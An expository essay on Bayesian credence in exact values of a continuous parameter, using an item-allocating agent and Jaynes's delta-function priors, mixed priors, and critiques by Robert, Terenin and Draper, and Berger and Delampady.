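# Assigning credence to exact objectives in a continuous space of possibilities

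## Credence, objectives and the problem of exact values

An agent's objective is whatever the agent aims at, and people who deal with an agent often have to infer its objective from what it does. The possible objectives can form a continuum, as when they differ in a weight that can take any value between 0 and 1. People usually represent uncertainty about such a weight by spreading probability smoothly over its range, which gives every exact value probability zero. An observer who reasons this way can become very confident that the weight is near one half, but can never give more than zero probability to its being exactly one half.

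The problem of exact values is clearly more than a technicality for some objectives, since the rule "treat the two of them equally" picks out a single point and no neighbourhood around it. The problem belongs to epistemology and probability theory, and the physicist E. T. Jaynes had a simple mathematical solution, a distribution with jumps at the values in question. Deciding where the jumps should go and how large they should be is harder.

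### The allocator

An allocator gives out identical items one at a time, each to Ann or Bob. Its objective sets the share w, between 0 and 1, that Ann should get. It assigns each item independently at random, to Ann with probability w and to Bob with probability 1 − w. An observer sees who gets each item but not w, and wants to know whether w is exactly 1/2.

The observer's credence in a possibility is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes two norms for credences that most Bayesians accept. At any one time, credences should obey the rules of probability, so none is negative and those over a full list of rival possibilities sum to 1. When evidence arrives, the observer should set the credence in every possibility that conflicts with it to 0 and scale up the rest by a common factor. The credences before the evidence are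 the prior, and those after it are the posterior.

Bayes' rule turns the second norm into a formula. For a hypothesis H and data D,

P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) / P(D),

where P(H) is the prior, P(D | H) is the probability of the data if H is true, and P(D) is the probability of the data averaged over all the hypotheses, each weighted by its prior.

Suppose the observer knows that w is 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4, and starts with credence 1/3 in each. The first four items go to Ann, Ann, Bob and Ann. The probability of that sequence is w × w × (1 − w) × w, which is 3/256, 16/256 and 27/256 for the three candidates. Because the priors are equal, the posteriors are in the ratio 3 : 16 : 27, and dividing by the total of 46 gives about 0.07, 0.35 and 0.59. The observer's credence that w is exactly 1/2 rises from 0.33 to 0.35. Updating works in this ordinary way as long as the list of candidates is finite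 and each starts with credence above zero.

But the observer usually has no such list. Why those three shares and not 0.3, or 0.4127?

### From ranges to a single point

*An Essay towards solving a Problem in the Doctrine of Chances*, the founding work of the field, already dealt with the whole continuum. Richard Price sent it to the Royal Society in 1763, after the death of its author, his friend Bayes. In it, Bayes imagined a level square table. Someone throws a ball onto the table and draws a line through the place where it stops. Then someone throws a second ball repeatedly and counts how often it stops on a given side of the line. In the terms of the example, the first ball sets w and each later throw is an item for Ann or for Bob. Bayes showed that the chance of the first ball stopping between any two points along the edge is the distance between them divided by the length of the edge.

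Bayes asked for the chance that an unknown probability lies "between any two degrees of probability that can be named". On his table, the chance that it equals exactly one named degree would have been zero.

In modern terms, Bayes used a uniform density. A density is a function, and the area under its curve over a range is the probability of that range. The uniform density on the line from 0 to 1 has height 1 everywhere, so the observer's credence that w lies between 0.2 and 0.5 is 0.3, the width of the range.

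We can also express the same opinion with the cumulative distribution G(q), the credence that w is at most q. Under the uniform density G(q) = q, so G(0.5) = 0.5 and G(1) = 1. Jaynes (1995) starts with this function in the section of *Probability Theory* called *Continuous probability distribution functions*. He notes that, for any chosen q, "the quantity is at most q" and "the quantity is greater than q" are ordinary propositions, and exactly one of them is true. The rules for finite lists of propositions therefore apply to them without a new theory of the infinite. G never falls as q rises, and the credence that w is above a but no higher than b is G(b) − G(a). Where G rises smoothly, its slope is the density.

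The range from 1/2 − e to 1/2 + e, where 0 < e ≤ 1/2, has width 2e, so under the uniform density the observer's credence that w lies in it is 2e. With e = 0.001, for example, the credence is 0.002. If w is exactly 1/2, it lies in every such range, so the credence that w = 1/2 is at most 2e for every e. Because e can be arbitrarily small, that credence must be zero.

The same is true of non-uniform densities. However sharply a density peaks at one half, the area under it over a range around that value shrinks to zero as the range narrows to a point.

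### A tall density is not a probability

Evidence reshapes the density. With a continuum of hypotheses, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bayesian Epistemology* remark, an integral takes the place of the sum in Bayes' rule, and otherwise the procedure is the same. If k of n items have gone to Ann and the prior was uniform, the posterior density at w is

(n + 1) × C(n, k) × w^k × (1 − w)^(n − k),

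where C(n, k) is the number of orders in which k of the n items could have gone to her. Suppose that exactly half the items go to Ann, which is as kind to the hypothesis w = 1/2 as the draws can be.

| Items seen, half of them to Ann | Density at w = 1/2 | Credence that w is between 0.49 and 0.51 | Credence that w = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 100 | 8.04 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 79.8 | 0.95 | 0 |

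The middle columns show an observer learning a good deal. The growing density is a rate, probability per unit of w, and not a degree of belief in the exact value. It can therefore reach 79.8, although no probability can exceed 1. It also depends on the units. If the observer writes Ann's share as a percentage, the same opinion has a density of 0.798 at 50, a hundred times lower. On either scale, a narrow range around a point of high density holds more credence than an equally narrow range around a point of low density.

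### Why more draws do not help

The zeros in the last column are permanent. *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences* (Easwaran, 2014) gives a short argument for this in a note. Let H be the proposition that w is exactly 1/2, with prior credence zero, and let D be any data with nonzero probability.

1. H and D together cannot be more probable than H alone. So P(H and D) is at most P(H), which is 0.
2. Conditional credence obeys the rule P(H | D) × P(D) = P(H and D). So the product on the left is 0.
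3. P(D) is not 0. So P(H | D) is 0.

The posterior then serves as the prior for the next batch of items, and the same argument applies, so no finite number of draws raises the observer's credence above zero.

The allocator's draws always meet the condition on D. Under the uniform prior every count from 0 to n is equally probable, so fifty items out of a hundred for Ann has probability 1/101, or about 0.0099. If w is exactly 1/2, the same count has probability 0.0796, which is about eight times as high. The observer therefore multiplies the prior for the exact value by eight, but a prior of zero stays at zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia's tutorial makes the same exception: when a hypothesis predicted surprising evidence, the credence in it rises sharply "unless it is zero to begin with".

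Easwaran acknowledges a gap in the proof: step 3 fails if the evidence had prior probability zero. For example, if the observer learns for certain that w is either 1/2 or 1/3, that evidence had prior probability zero under a density, so dividing P(H and D) by P(D) means dividing zero by zero. Some theories of conditional probability, including Karl Popper's, take conditional credences as basic and allow the credence in H given D to be anything from 0 to 1 in this case. The exception is narrow, because every finite sequence of draws had positive prior probability, so watching items go to Ann and Bob never yields such evidence.

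The trouble therefore lies in the prior, which the observer chose. Jaynes insisted that nobody can defend a claim about what they know after seeing the data without saying what they knew before. Bayesians disagree about how free the choice of prior is. Subjective Bayesians permit any prior that obeys the rules of probability, while objective Bayesians also want credence spread evenly over certain possibilities unless there is a reason to do otherwise. A uniform density is about as dogmatic as possible on whether w is exactly 1/2, because it gives that value zero credence, even though it looks like the most modest way to follow the objective Bayesian policy.

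### Zero is not the same as impossible

Giving an exact value zero credence is dogmatic, but it doesn't amount to calling that value impossible. The allocator has some objective, so w has some value, and whichever value it has, the observer's credence in it was zero. Something with probability zero is therefore true. The zeros are also consistent with a total probability of 1. Probabilities add over a finite list of separate possibilities, or over an endless list that can be numbered first, second, third and so on, but the points between 0 and 1 can't be numbered that way.

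No possibility the observer entertains makes "w is 3/2" true, but one of them makes "w is exactly 1/2" true. November (2019), in *Zero Probability*, bases the distinction mainly on the fact that an event containing at least one possibility remains possible whatever number it is assigned. Ordinary real-valued credences assign 0 to both claims, so the number alone doesn't distinguish them. Easwaran finds this tolerable because a person's state of opinion includes the set of live possibilities as well as the numbers assigned to them. Others hold that a rational person must give every live possibility a credence above zero, a requirement called regularity.

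November also points out that, on some interpretations, one event can have several probabilities. In the allocator's case, a designer who set w to 0.5 has credence 1 that w is exactly 1/2, while an observer with a smooth prior has credence 0.

The zero still has practical effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a simple link between belief and betting, in which someone with credence a in a claim should be willing to pay up to 100 × a dollars for a ticket worth $100 if the claim is true. The observer with the smooth prior should therefore pay nothing for a ticket on w = 1/2, whether before the first item or after ten thousand even ones, although most people watching that allocator would pay something.

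### Why anyone asks about exact objectives

For many quantities, such as the length of a rod, a narrow range is precise enough. Objectives are often different, because people and institutions adopt them as rules that specify exact values. "Equal shares", for example, means w = 1/2. An allocator with w = 0.5003 would produce almost the same handouts, but it would favour Ann, and Bob could fairly complain.

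Zero is another value of this sort. An objective that gives someone's interests no weight differs in kind from one that gives them a tiny weight, because even a tiny weight can break a tie. The same goes for the rate at which an agent discounts future benefits, since any nonzero rate, however small, makes a large difference over a long enough time. A benefit 10,000 years away counts in full at a rate of exactly zero, but at 0.1% a year it counts for only about 1/22,000 of its value (1/1.001^10,000).

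The simplest reason to give an exact value some credence is that somebody may have specified it. If a designer typed 0.5 into the allocator's settings, then exactly 0.5 is the true answer to the observer's question, and a prior that gives it no credence excludes the true answer from the start.

### The observer's question and the agent's

So far, an observer has been asking what this agent's objective is. The value of w is a fact about the allocator, and the draws are evidence about that value.

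The allocator itself can be unsure whether it is pursuing the intended objective. Suppose it can read its own setting and knows that w is 0.5, but is unsure what share, v, the people it works for want Ann to have. Its draws provide no evidence about v, because they depend only on w, so its evidence has to come from instructions, complaints and corrections. The mathematics is the same, however. If the allocator spreads its credence over v with a density, its credence that v is exactly 0.5 is zero, and the same holds for any other value it could give w. Whichever value it chooses, it will be certain that w differs from v, though the difference may be very small.

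"Hitting the target" can also refer to results, which are a separate matter. An allocator with w at exactly 1/2 splits a hundred items fifty-fifty only about 8 percent of the time, and it can never split a hundred and one items evenly. An uneven tally therefore doesn't prove that the objective is unequal, and Ann and Bob can receive equal numbers of items from an allocator that favours one of them.

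## Jaynes's method: a cumulative distribution with jumps

The rules of probability don't require a smooth prior. The cumulative distribution G(q), the credence that the unknown quantity is at most q, can never fall as q rises, but it can jump. Suppose it jumps from 0.4 to 0.6 at q = 1/2. The extra 0.2 is the credence that the quantity is exactly 1/2, because that is the only possibility that "at most 1/2" includes and "at most q" excludes for every q below 1/2.

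Jaynes worked this out with his running example of a factory machine that makes widgets. An imaginary robot that reasons strictly by the rules of probability inspects the widgets one at a time to learn f, the fraction that are defective.

### From finite rules to a jump

In *Continuous probability distribution functions*, Jaynes derives the credence in a range from three propositions:

- A: f is at most a
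- B: f is at most b
- W: f is above a but no higher than b

B is true exactly when A or W is true, and A and W can't both be true. The sum rule for exclusive propositions therefore gives P(B) = P(A) + P(W). Since P(A) is G(a) and P(B) is G(b), P(W), the credence in the range, is G(b) − G(a). This holds even where G isn't differentiable and so has no density.

The range in W includes its upper end b but not its lower end a, so when b = 1/2 the range contains 1/2 for every a below 1/2. The credence that the quantity is exactly 1/2 is therefore at most G(1/2) − G(a) for every such a. As a approaches 1/2 from below, this difference shrinks to zero if G is smooth, but never drops below 0.2 if G jumps by 0.2 at 1/2.

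This shows only that the credence in the exact value is at most 0.2. An observer could obey every rule about finitely many propositions and still give no credence to 1/2 itself, while giving at least 0.2 to every range that runs from some a below 1/2 up to, but not including, 1/2. That would be a very strange opinion, and Jaynes rules it out by taking a limit.

### A peak of fixed area

If a density has a narrow rectangular peak centred on 1/2, with width 2e and height 0.2/(2e), the area of the peak is 0.2 whatever e is. The height is 1 when e = 0.1 and 100 when e = 0.001. G rises by 0.2 across the peak, more steeply as e shrinks, and in the limit it jumps by 0.2 at 1/2. Jaynes describes the same limit in terms of the density. The peak becomes a delta function, which represents a discrete hypothesis, and its area is the probability of that hypothesis.

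The delta function δ(w − 1/2) is shorthand for a peak at 1/2 with no width and an area of 1, so 0.2 × δ(w − 1/2) stands for a credence of 0.2 that w is exactly 1/2. No ordinary function has such a peak, because a function that is zero everywhere except at one point has no area under it.

Every density in the sequence, however narrow its peak, gives the exact value 1/2 a credence of zero, so the limit of that credence is also zero. But the credence in any fixed range around 1/2 eventually stays at 0.2 or more. Jaynes keeps this second quantity, the area under the density near 1/2, and is open about this being a choice. He cites Carl Friedrich Gauss for the view that singular mathematics is ambiguous until somebody specifies the limiting process, and adds that the real question is which definition is useful. Keeping the area lets the jump express the observer's opinion that the exact value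 may be the true one.

### Three defect rates

Jaynes's example of a distribution with jumps comes from a mistake his robot makes. A factory has eleven machines. Ten make one defective widget in six, and the other makes one in three. The robot receives a box without knowing which machine made it, so it starts with credence 10/11 that the defect rate f is 1/6 and 1/11 that f is 1/3. Jaynes shows in *Multiple hypothesis testing* that if the robot tests fifty widgets and all are defective, it becomes almost certain that the box came from the one-in-three machine, at odds of about 10^14 to 1. A person would suspect that something had gone badly wrong with the machine, but the robot has no such hypothesis. Jaynes adds one, a defect rate of 99/100, and gives it a prior credence of one in a million.

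In *Testing an infinite number of hypotheses*, he then writes the whole prior as a single density (his equation 4.65):

g(f) = (10/11)(1 − 10^−6) δ(f − 1/6) + (1/11)(1 − 10^−6) δ(f − 1/3) + 10^−6 δ(f − 99/100).

The factor (1 − 10^−6) scales down the two original credences so that all three sum to 1. The cumulative distribution G for this prior is a step function. It is 0 until f reaches 1/6, where it jumps to about 0.909. It then jumps to 0.999999 at 1/3 and to 1 at 99/100.

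Ten defective widgets in a row change the heights of the steps as follows.

| Defect rate | Jump before | Probability of ten defectives in a row | Product | Jump after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 0.909 | 1.65 × 10^−8 | 1.50 × 10^−8 | 0.006 |
| 1/3 | 0.0909 | 1.69 × 10^−5 | 1.54 × 10^−6 | 0.63 |
| 99/100 | 0.000001 | 0.904 | 9.04 × 10^−7 | 0.37 |

The products sum to 2.46 × 10^−6, and dividing each of them by that total gives the last column. An eleventh defective widget raises the robot's credence in the 99/100 hypothesis to 0.63, from a starting value of one in a million. Jaynes compares this hypothesis to a fire extinguisher, which does nothing until somebody needs it. If the starting credence had been zero, it would still be zero after eleven defective widgets.

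Evidence changes the heights of the jumps but never moves them or adds new ones. If the machine's true defect rate is 1/2, the robot can't discover this, because G is flat around 1/2. It will instead grow more and more certain that the rate is 1/3, the candidate that fits the data best. (Jaynes calculates that the 99/100 hypothesis gains in the long run only if more than about 79 percent of the widgets are defective.) So a prior made entirely of jumps rules out every value between the jumps, which is the opposite of a smooth prior's fault.

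The same updating formula works for both kinds of prior. After finding n defectives among N widgets, the robot multiplies its density by f^n × (1 − f)^(N − n) and rescales the result to total 1. Jaynes notes that all the earlier calculations in his chapter are special cases of this formula.

The formula f^n × (1 − f)^(N − n) gives the probability of the data for an exact f, so using it with the smooth part of a density needs some justification. A density assigns credence to short ranges, so the robot needs the probability of the data given that f lies in a short range. Jaynes treats the range as a finite set of candidate values, which makes this probability an average of the probabilities at those values, weighted by their priors. Because the formula varies continuously with f, the average approaches the value at a point as the range narrows around it. If the problem has a second unknown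 quantity, the answer can depend on how the range narrows, which is the source of the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox.

### A mixed prior for the allocator

An observer who suspects that the allocator's share w is exactly 1/2, but who doesn't want to rule out 0.3 or 0.4127, can put a jump and a density together. Let p be the credence that w is exactly 1/2, and spread the remaining 1 − p uniformly:

g(w) = p δ(w − 1/2) + (1 − p).

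The cumulative distribution G(q) is (1 − p)q for q below 1/2 and (1 − p)q + p for q at or above 1/2. With p = 0.2, G rises linearly from 0 to 0.4, jumps to 0.6 at q = 1/2, and then rises linearly to 1.

The credence that w lies within e of 1/2 is p + 2e(1 − p), compared with 2e under the uniform prior. As the observer narrows this range, the first credence approaches p and the second approaches 0.

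| Range | Uniform prior | Mixed prior, p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.36 |
| 0.49 to 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.216 |
| 0.499 to 0.501 | 0.002 | 0.2016 |
| Exactly 1/2 | 0 | 0.2 |

Unlike the height of a density, the size of a jump doesn't depend on units. If the observer writes Ann's share as a percentage, G still rises by 0.2, but at 50 instead of 1/2. The observer should now be willing to pay up to $20 for the $100 ticket on w = 1/2.

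Evidence can now reach the exact value. If fifty of the first hundred items go to Ann, a count about eight times as probable under w = 1/2 as under the uniform density (0.0796 against 0.0099), the credence in exactly 1/2 becomes

(0.2 × 0.0796) / (0.2 × 0.0796 + 0.8 × 0.0099) = 0.67.

The method extends to several exact values. An observer who thinks the allocator might also give Ann everything or nothing can add jumps at 0 and 1. In general, the mixed prior has jumps of sizes p1, p2 and so on at the chosen values, and a density over the rest that integrates to 1 minus the sum of the jumps.

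A jump of 0.2 at equal shares means that the observer assigns probability 0.2 to the allocator using equal shares, not that the allocator uses them a fifth of the time. The unknown quantity is a constant, and the observer's probability is spread over its possible values. Jaynes insisted on this distinction and thought that missing it caused a lot of bad statistics. An allocator that switched between settings would require a different calculation.

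### Most exact values still get zero

The observer cannot put a jump at every value between 0 and 1, however small the jumps are, so some exact objectives must start with zero credence.

For any whole number n, at most n jumps can have size 1/n or more. If there were n + 1, their sizes would sum to at least (n + 1)/n, which is more than 1, and the credences in separate possibilities can't sum to more than 1. So at most one exact value can have a credence of 1, at most two can have 1/2 or more, and at most a thousand can have 0.001 or more.

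Every jump has a positive size, so its size is at least 1/n for some whole number n. The observer can number all the jumps by listing first any of size 1, then any others of size at least 1/2, then any others of size at least 1/3, and so on. Each stage adds finitely many jumps, and every jump appears at some stage. Mathematicians call a collection that can be numbered this way countable.

Georg Cantor proved that no such list can contain all the points between 0 and 1. So under any cumulative distribution, all but countably many of the exact values must have zero credence.

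An observer can still give some credence to every share that is a ratio of whole numbers. All the fractions between 0 and 1 fit on one list, so the observer could give the first a jump of 1/2, the next 1/4, the next 1/8, and so on. But the remaining numbers, such as 1/√2, are too many to list, so the observer has to choose which of them, if any, get a jump.

### The finite-sets policy

That proof relies on comparing the sizes of infinite collections, which Jaynes distrusted. In the preface to his book, he says that his rules apply only to finite sets and to infinite sets that arise as well-behaved limits of finite ones. He blames the paradoxes of probability theory on people who start with an infinite set and then ask questions whose answers depend on a limit they never specified.

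Jaynes's example is the probability that a whole number is even, which he says can be anything between 0 and 1. In the usual order, the share of even numbers tends to 1/2. In the order 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4 and so on, with two odd numbers before each even one, every whole number still appears exactly once, but the share of even numbers tends to 1/3. In his view, the "set of all whole numbers" has no probabilities until someone specifies how to build it up.

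Jaynes also based the policy on his justification for the rules of probability. He relied on work by the physicist Richard Cox, who argued that any system of plausible reasoning that meets a few common-sense requirements must follow those rules. Jaynes regarded Cox's theorems as established only for finite sets of propositions, so he thought they did not justify applying the rules directly to an infinite set.

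Jaynes also claimed that real problems never need infinite sets. A machine makes a finite number of widgets in its working life. If it makes 10^8, the defective fraction must be a whole-number multiple of 10^−8, and the continuum is only a convenient approximation to this finite list of possible values. If he is right, no observer ever faces the problem of exact values, because every possible value can have credence above zero.

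The claim is correct for a defect rate that means "the share of all the widgets this machine will ever make", but it doesn't carry over to the allocator. The share of items that Ann ends up with is discrete in this way, but w is the setting the allocator uses to hand out items. An allocator with w at exactly 1/2 could easily give her 50,003,000 items out of a hundred million, so the number of items doesn't limit the values w can take. The setting may still be discrete for another reason, such as a computer storing it to a limited number of digits.

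Even then, discreteness helps much less than a jump. Suppose w must be a multiple of 10^−8 and the observer spreads credence evenly over the 100,000,001 possibilities. Exactly 1/2 starts with a credence of about 10^−8, which is positive, so evidence can raise it. But ten thousand items split evenly between Ann and Bob raise it only to about 8 × 10^−7, because that evidence supports 0.50000001 almost as strongly as 0.5. A finer grid would make this credence even smaller. The mixed prior expresses the opinion that one half is special, which no fact about the number of digits can express.

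### Functions and measures

The statistician Christian Robert (2011), in *Probability Theory revisited*, a set of lecture slides on Jaynes's book, objects to the way Jaynes handles all this. He reproduces the density with three delta functions and accuses Jaynes of "confusing functions with measures". (The slides misprint the formula, with −10^−6 where Jaynes has 1 − 10^−6. Two of the weights then come out negative and the three sum to zero. The objection doesn't depend on the slip.)

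A measure assigns a size to sets of values. Length is a measure, and so is the observer's credence. A density is a function that converts one measure into another, so it is always defined relative to an underlying measure, called the dominating measure. For ordinary densities, that measure is length. A distribution with a jump gives positive credence to a single point, which has length zero. No function can convert zero length into positive credence, so the distribution has no density relative to length, although Jaynes writes one for it.

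The mixed prior is easy to repair by using an underlying measure that assigns each set its length, plus 1 if the set contains the point 1/2. Relative to this measure, the prior has an ordinary density, equal to p at 1/2 and to 1 − p everywhere else. Bayes' rule applies to this density and gives the same numbers as before. Robert is right about the mathematics, but the observer only has to change the notation.

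Jaynes expected this complaint. He tells readers who distrust delta functions that the issue is notation, not rigour, and refers them to Appendix B of the book, where he blames an "inappropriate definition of the term 'function'" (a line Robert quotes). He uses the word for both well-behaved functions and the well-behaved limits of sequences of them, which include delta functions. He adds that the standard alternative, integrating directly against G, would make his three-hypothesis prior awkward to write as a single equation. That seems overstated, since a sum of three step functions expresses it in one equation.

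Jaynes ends the appendix by asking readers for what he called mathematical courtesy. The mathematician Tom Leinster quotes the passage at length in *Jaynes on Mathematical Courtesy* (2014). Jaynes complains that modern readers try to find nonsense in what an author writes, and that authors respond by adding too many precautions to their results. In his "Emancipation Proclamation", he tells readers to assume that every function in the book is well-behaved enough for whatever he does with it. He leaves finding the most general conditions for a result to readers who care about them.

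A courteous reader has no trouble with the mixed prior, because "p times a delta function at 1/2" translates directly into "G jumps by p at 1/2". Courtesy helps less when the dispute is about whether a limit is well-behaved. Jaynes has no general definition of "well-behaved" to settle such a case, and telling the reader to assume that the limit is well-behaved assumes the point in dispute.

Robert also objects to the finite-sets policy itself, saying that the assumption that everything is finite "gives some intuition but breaks down in complex problems". He thinks Jaynes's treatment of densities is loose because Jaynes refuses to use measure theory, the standard mathematics of probability on infinite sets.

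### Extending the derivation to infinite sets

Bayesian non-parametric inference is central to *Rigorizing and Extending the Cox–Jaynes Derivation of Probability* (Terenin and Draper, 2015). In this kind of inference the unknown is a whole function, such as a curve relating two quantities or the cumulative distribution of a population, and there are too many possible functions to list. Statisticians routinely make such inferences, but under Jaynes's policy Cox's argument could not justify them.

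Cox's argument was also incomplete for finite sets. Terenin and Draper recount that Joseph Halpern constructed a way of assigning plausibilities that satisfies the Cox–Jaynes requirements but breaks the product rule of probability. Jeff Paris had already found an extra assumption that excludes such cases, but it requires the set of propositions to be infinite, so the theorem no longer covers the finite problems that Jaynes cared about most.

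Terenin and Draper propose new axioms that cover both finite and infinite sets, including uncountable ones, and they call Jaynes's policy overly cautious. Two of their axioms are central. The first, sequential continuity, requires that when a sequence of ever narrower propositions converges to a limit, the credences in those propositions converge to the credence in the limit. The second replaces Paris's assumption with, roughly, the assumption that anyone who can assess a list of possibilities could also add an irrelevant random number to the problem and then ignore it.

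The continuity axiom fills the gap that the finite rules left in the argument for jumps. The strange observer put a credence of 0.2 just below 1/2 and nothing on 1/2 itself. As a increases towards 1/2, the ranges from a up to but not including 1/2 shrink, and no value belongs to all of them. Under the axiom their credences must then shrink to zero, so the whole 0.2 must be assigned to exactly 1/2. The axiom therefore makes it a theorem that the jump in G at 1/2 is the credence in exactly 1/2, which Jaynes had to make a matter of definition.

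Despite its name, the axiom allows jumps. As q increases towards 1/2, the propositions "w is at most q" approach "w is below 1/2", which excludes the exact value. In the example, their credences approach 0.4, as the axiom requires, and G can still be 0.6 at 1/2 itself.

How much this proves depends on how compelling the axioms are. Terenin and Draper show that, for anyone who already accepts the rules for finite lists, sequential continuity is equivalent to countable additivity, the rule that lets credences add up over endless numbered lists. People who reject that rule, as the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti did, will reject the axiom too. Terenin and Draper also concede that their replacement for Paris's assumption is mathematically at least as strong as his, but defend it as more natural. They answer the claim that the world is finite by arguing that, even if it has finitely many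 states, an observer may still find it useful to describe uncertainty about them with infinitely many propositions. I think this reply is stronger than defending either axiom requires.

Some versions of Cox's argument can't extend to a continuum. The post *Bayesian probability theory as extended logic* announces a newer theorem of the same type for propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not". One of its requirements is that if A implies B but B doesn't imply A, then A must be strictly less plausible than B. A commenter noticed that this gives every logically possible world a probability above zero. A contradiction implies every claim, but a claim that might be true doesn't imply a contradiction, so it must be strictly more plausible than one. Applied to every claim of the form "w is exactly q", the requirement would put a jump at every point between 0 and 1, which the counting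 argument rules out. So anyone reasoning about a continuum with ordinary real-number credences has to drop or weaken the requirement.

### Where the jumps go

Jaynes's robot could work out the positions and sizes of its first two jumps because it knew that there were eleven machines, how many were of each kind, and their defect rates. Jaynes himself chose the jump at 99/100, and its size of one in a million, to make the robot suitably sceptical.

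The allocator's observer has no inventory of allocators, and the rules of probability allow a jump at 0.5003 as well as one at 0.5, with any size from 0 to 1. Observers who choose different sizes can apply the method correctly to the same evidence and reach very different credences. After fifty of a hundred items have gone to Ann, an observer who started with a jump of p = 0.01 at 1/2 has a credence of 0.075 that w is exactly 1/2, while one who started with p = 0.5 has a credence of 0.89.

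Robert quotes Jaynes as saying that there is no universal rule for assigning priors, only a handful of fairly general principles. When the robot knows only that a machine can make both good and bad widgets, Jaynes gives it a uniform density with no jumps, which he calls the only honest way to describe what it knows. On his view, then, an observer needs some definite information about the allocator before putting a jump anywhere.

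## Where finite intervals fail to stand in for exact values

An observer could avoid jumps altogether by asking whether w lies between 0.499 and 0.501 instead of whether it is exactly 1/2. A smooth density gives that range some credence, which evidence can raise, and the observer never has to decide where a jump should go. This interval approach is an attempt to derive a credence for an exact value from the credences of ranges or grid cells of some width. It often works well, but only under conditions that can easily stop holding for an observer of the allocator.

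### When a range behaves like a point

Draws have limited precision, as measurements do. If w is 1/2, Ann's share of n items typically differs from 1/2 by about 0.5/√n, the standard error. After 100 items this is 0.05, so an allocator with w = 0.501 produces practically the same handouts as one with w = 0.5.

In *Testing Precise Hypotheses*, Berger and Delampady (1987) doubt that people who say vitamin C has no effect on colds mean an effect of exactly zero, since it surely has some minuscule effect. The realistic hypothesis is a narrow range around zero, and the matching prior is a density with a sharp spike there. Because the range's width and the spike's shape are hard to specify, they ask when a statistician can put the spike's credence on exactly zero instead. They measure the difference this makes to the Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis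 than under another. For bell-shaped measurement errors, they find that the replacement changes the Bayes factor by about 10 percent at most if the range is no wider than half a standard error.

The range from 0.499 to 0.501 is one twenty-fifth as wide as the standard error after 100 items. An even split of those items favours exactly 1/2 over a uniform density by a factor of 8.04, and the range over the values outside it by a factor of 8.15. After a million items the standard error is 0.0005, so the range is four standard errors wide. An even split then favours the exact value by a factor of about 800 and the range by a factor of about 10,500.

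The half-a-standard-error rule lets the range stand in for the exact value up to about 15,600 items. The rule is rough because Berger and Delampady prove their bound only for data at least one standard error away from the exact value. For an even split of 15,600 items, the two factors already differ by 23 percent.

This result helps the interval approach only if the range starts with a suitable credence. Berger and Delampady assess that credence directly, by asking how probable it is that vitamin C has a negligible effect, and they put all of it in the spike. An observer with a uniform density has no spike and gives the range a credence of 0.002. So a spike and a jump can replace each other while data are scarce, but a uniform density can't replace either of them.

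Sometimes people want to know about the range itself. Casella and Roger Berger (1987) replied that precise hypotheses like those in the paper they were answering are not common. Chakraborty, Murray and colleagues (2024), in *A unified Bayesian framework for interval hypothesis testing in clinical trials*, argue for testing ranges instead of points, partly because the usual P-value doesn't measure how large an effect is. If Bob cares only about how many items he gets, an allocator with w = 0.501 gives him just one item fewer per thousand, so knowing the range is enough, but it isn't enough if he wants to know whether the allocator treats him as Ann's equal.

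Shrinking ranges also give the correct Bayes factor for an exact value. Under the uniform prior, a narrow range of width 2e around 1/2 has credence 2e, and observing an even split of 100 items raises this to about 8.04 × 2e. Both credences go to zero as the range narrows, but their ratio approaches about 8.04, which is the posterior density at 1/2 divided by the prior density there. *baymedr* (2019), a software package for analysing clinical trials, uses this limit to compute Bayes factors for exact values.

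In practice the range can't be too narrow. *Bayes Factor Testing of Linear and Nonlinear Effects in Additive Gaussian Process* (2026) uses a narrow range to test whether an effect is exactly linear. It notes that a narrower range is more accurate in principle but leaves fewer simulated values inside it. For example, suppose a computer draws 10,000 values of w from the posterior after 10,000 evenly split items. About 16 will fall in a range of width 0.00002 around 1/2, but only one or two will fall in a range a tenth as wide, which is too few for a reliable estimate.

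So ranges can tell the observer what to multiply the credence in an exact value by, but they can't supply the credence itself.

### Confidence in a range

After an even split of 10,000 items, the observer with the uniform density is about 95 percent sure that w is between 0.49 and 0.51, but has no credence in exactly 1/2. An observer who started with a jump of 0.2 at 1/2 and a uniform density elsewhere has about 95 percent credence that w is exactly 1/2 after the same draws. Both would say they are confident that the allocator is fair, but they disagree about whether w is exactly 1/2.

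The same evidence can establish a range and refute an exact value within it. If 504,000 of a million items go to Ann, her share is eight standard errors above 1/2 but well inside the range from 0.49 to 0.51. Both observers become practically certain of the range, but the second observer's credence in exactly 1/2 falls from 0.2 to a few parts in a trillion, because the data are about 10^11 times less probable under w = 1/2 than under the uniform density.

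The inference fails in the other direction too. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of a decade of statistical practice, points out that a Bayes factor favouring an exact zero doesn't show that an effect is negligible, just as a test for negligible effects doesn't show that the effect is zero. For example, ten items split five and five favour a w of exactly 1/2 over the uniform density by a factor of 2.7. But an observer who starts with the uniform density and sees those items has only about 5 percent credence that w is between 0.49 and 0.51, because ten items are compatible with almost any share that isn't extreme.

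Another common practice is to compute a 95 percent range for the unknown quantity and reject any exact value outside it. Berger and Delampady call this wrong because it ignores whatever made the exact value special. The data may count only weakly against a value just outside the range, and the observer has to compare that value with the alternatives to know how strong the evidence is.

A jump in the cumulative probability distribution at the exact value fixes this failure. The observer then has one credence for the range and another for the exact value inside it, and the same data can raise one and lower the other.

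### Finer and finer grids

On a grid with a spacing of 10^−8, an even split of 10,000 items still left almost no credence in exactly 1/2. A coarser grid seems to do better. If the observer gives equal credence to each of the shares 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, the credence in exactly 1/2 starts at 1/101, and the same even split raises it to 0.79.

But that figure depends on the spacing.

| Spacing of the grid | Credence in 1/2 at the start | After 10,000 items, split evenly |
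|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.79 |
| 0.001 | 0.0010 | 0.08 |
| 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.00008 |

Changing only the list of values moves the observer from near certainty that the allocator uses equal shares to near certainty that it doesn't. With a spacing of 1/7, the list doesn't include 1/2.

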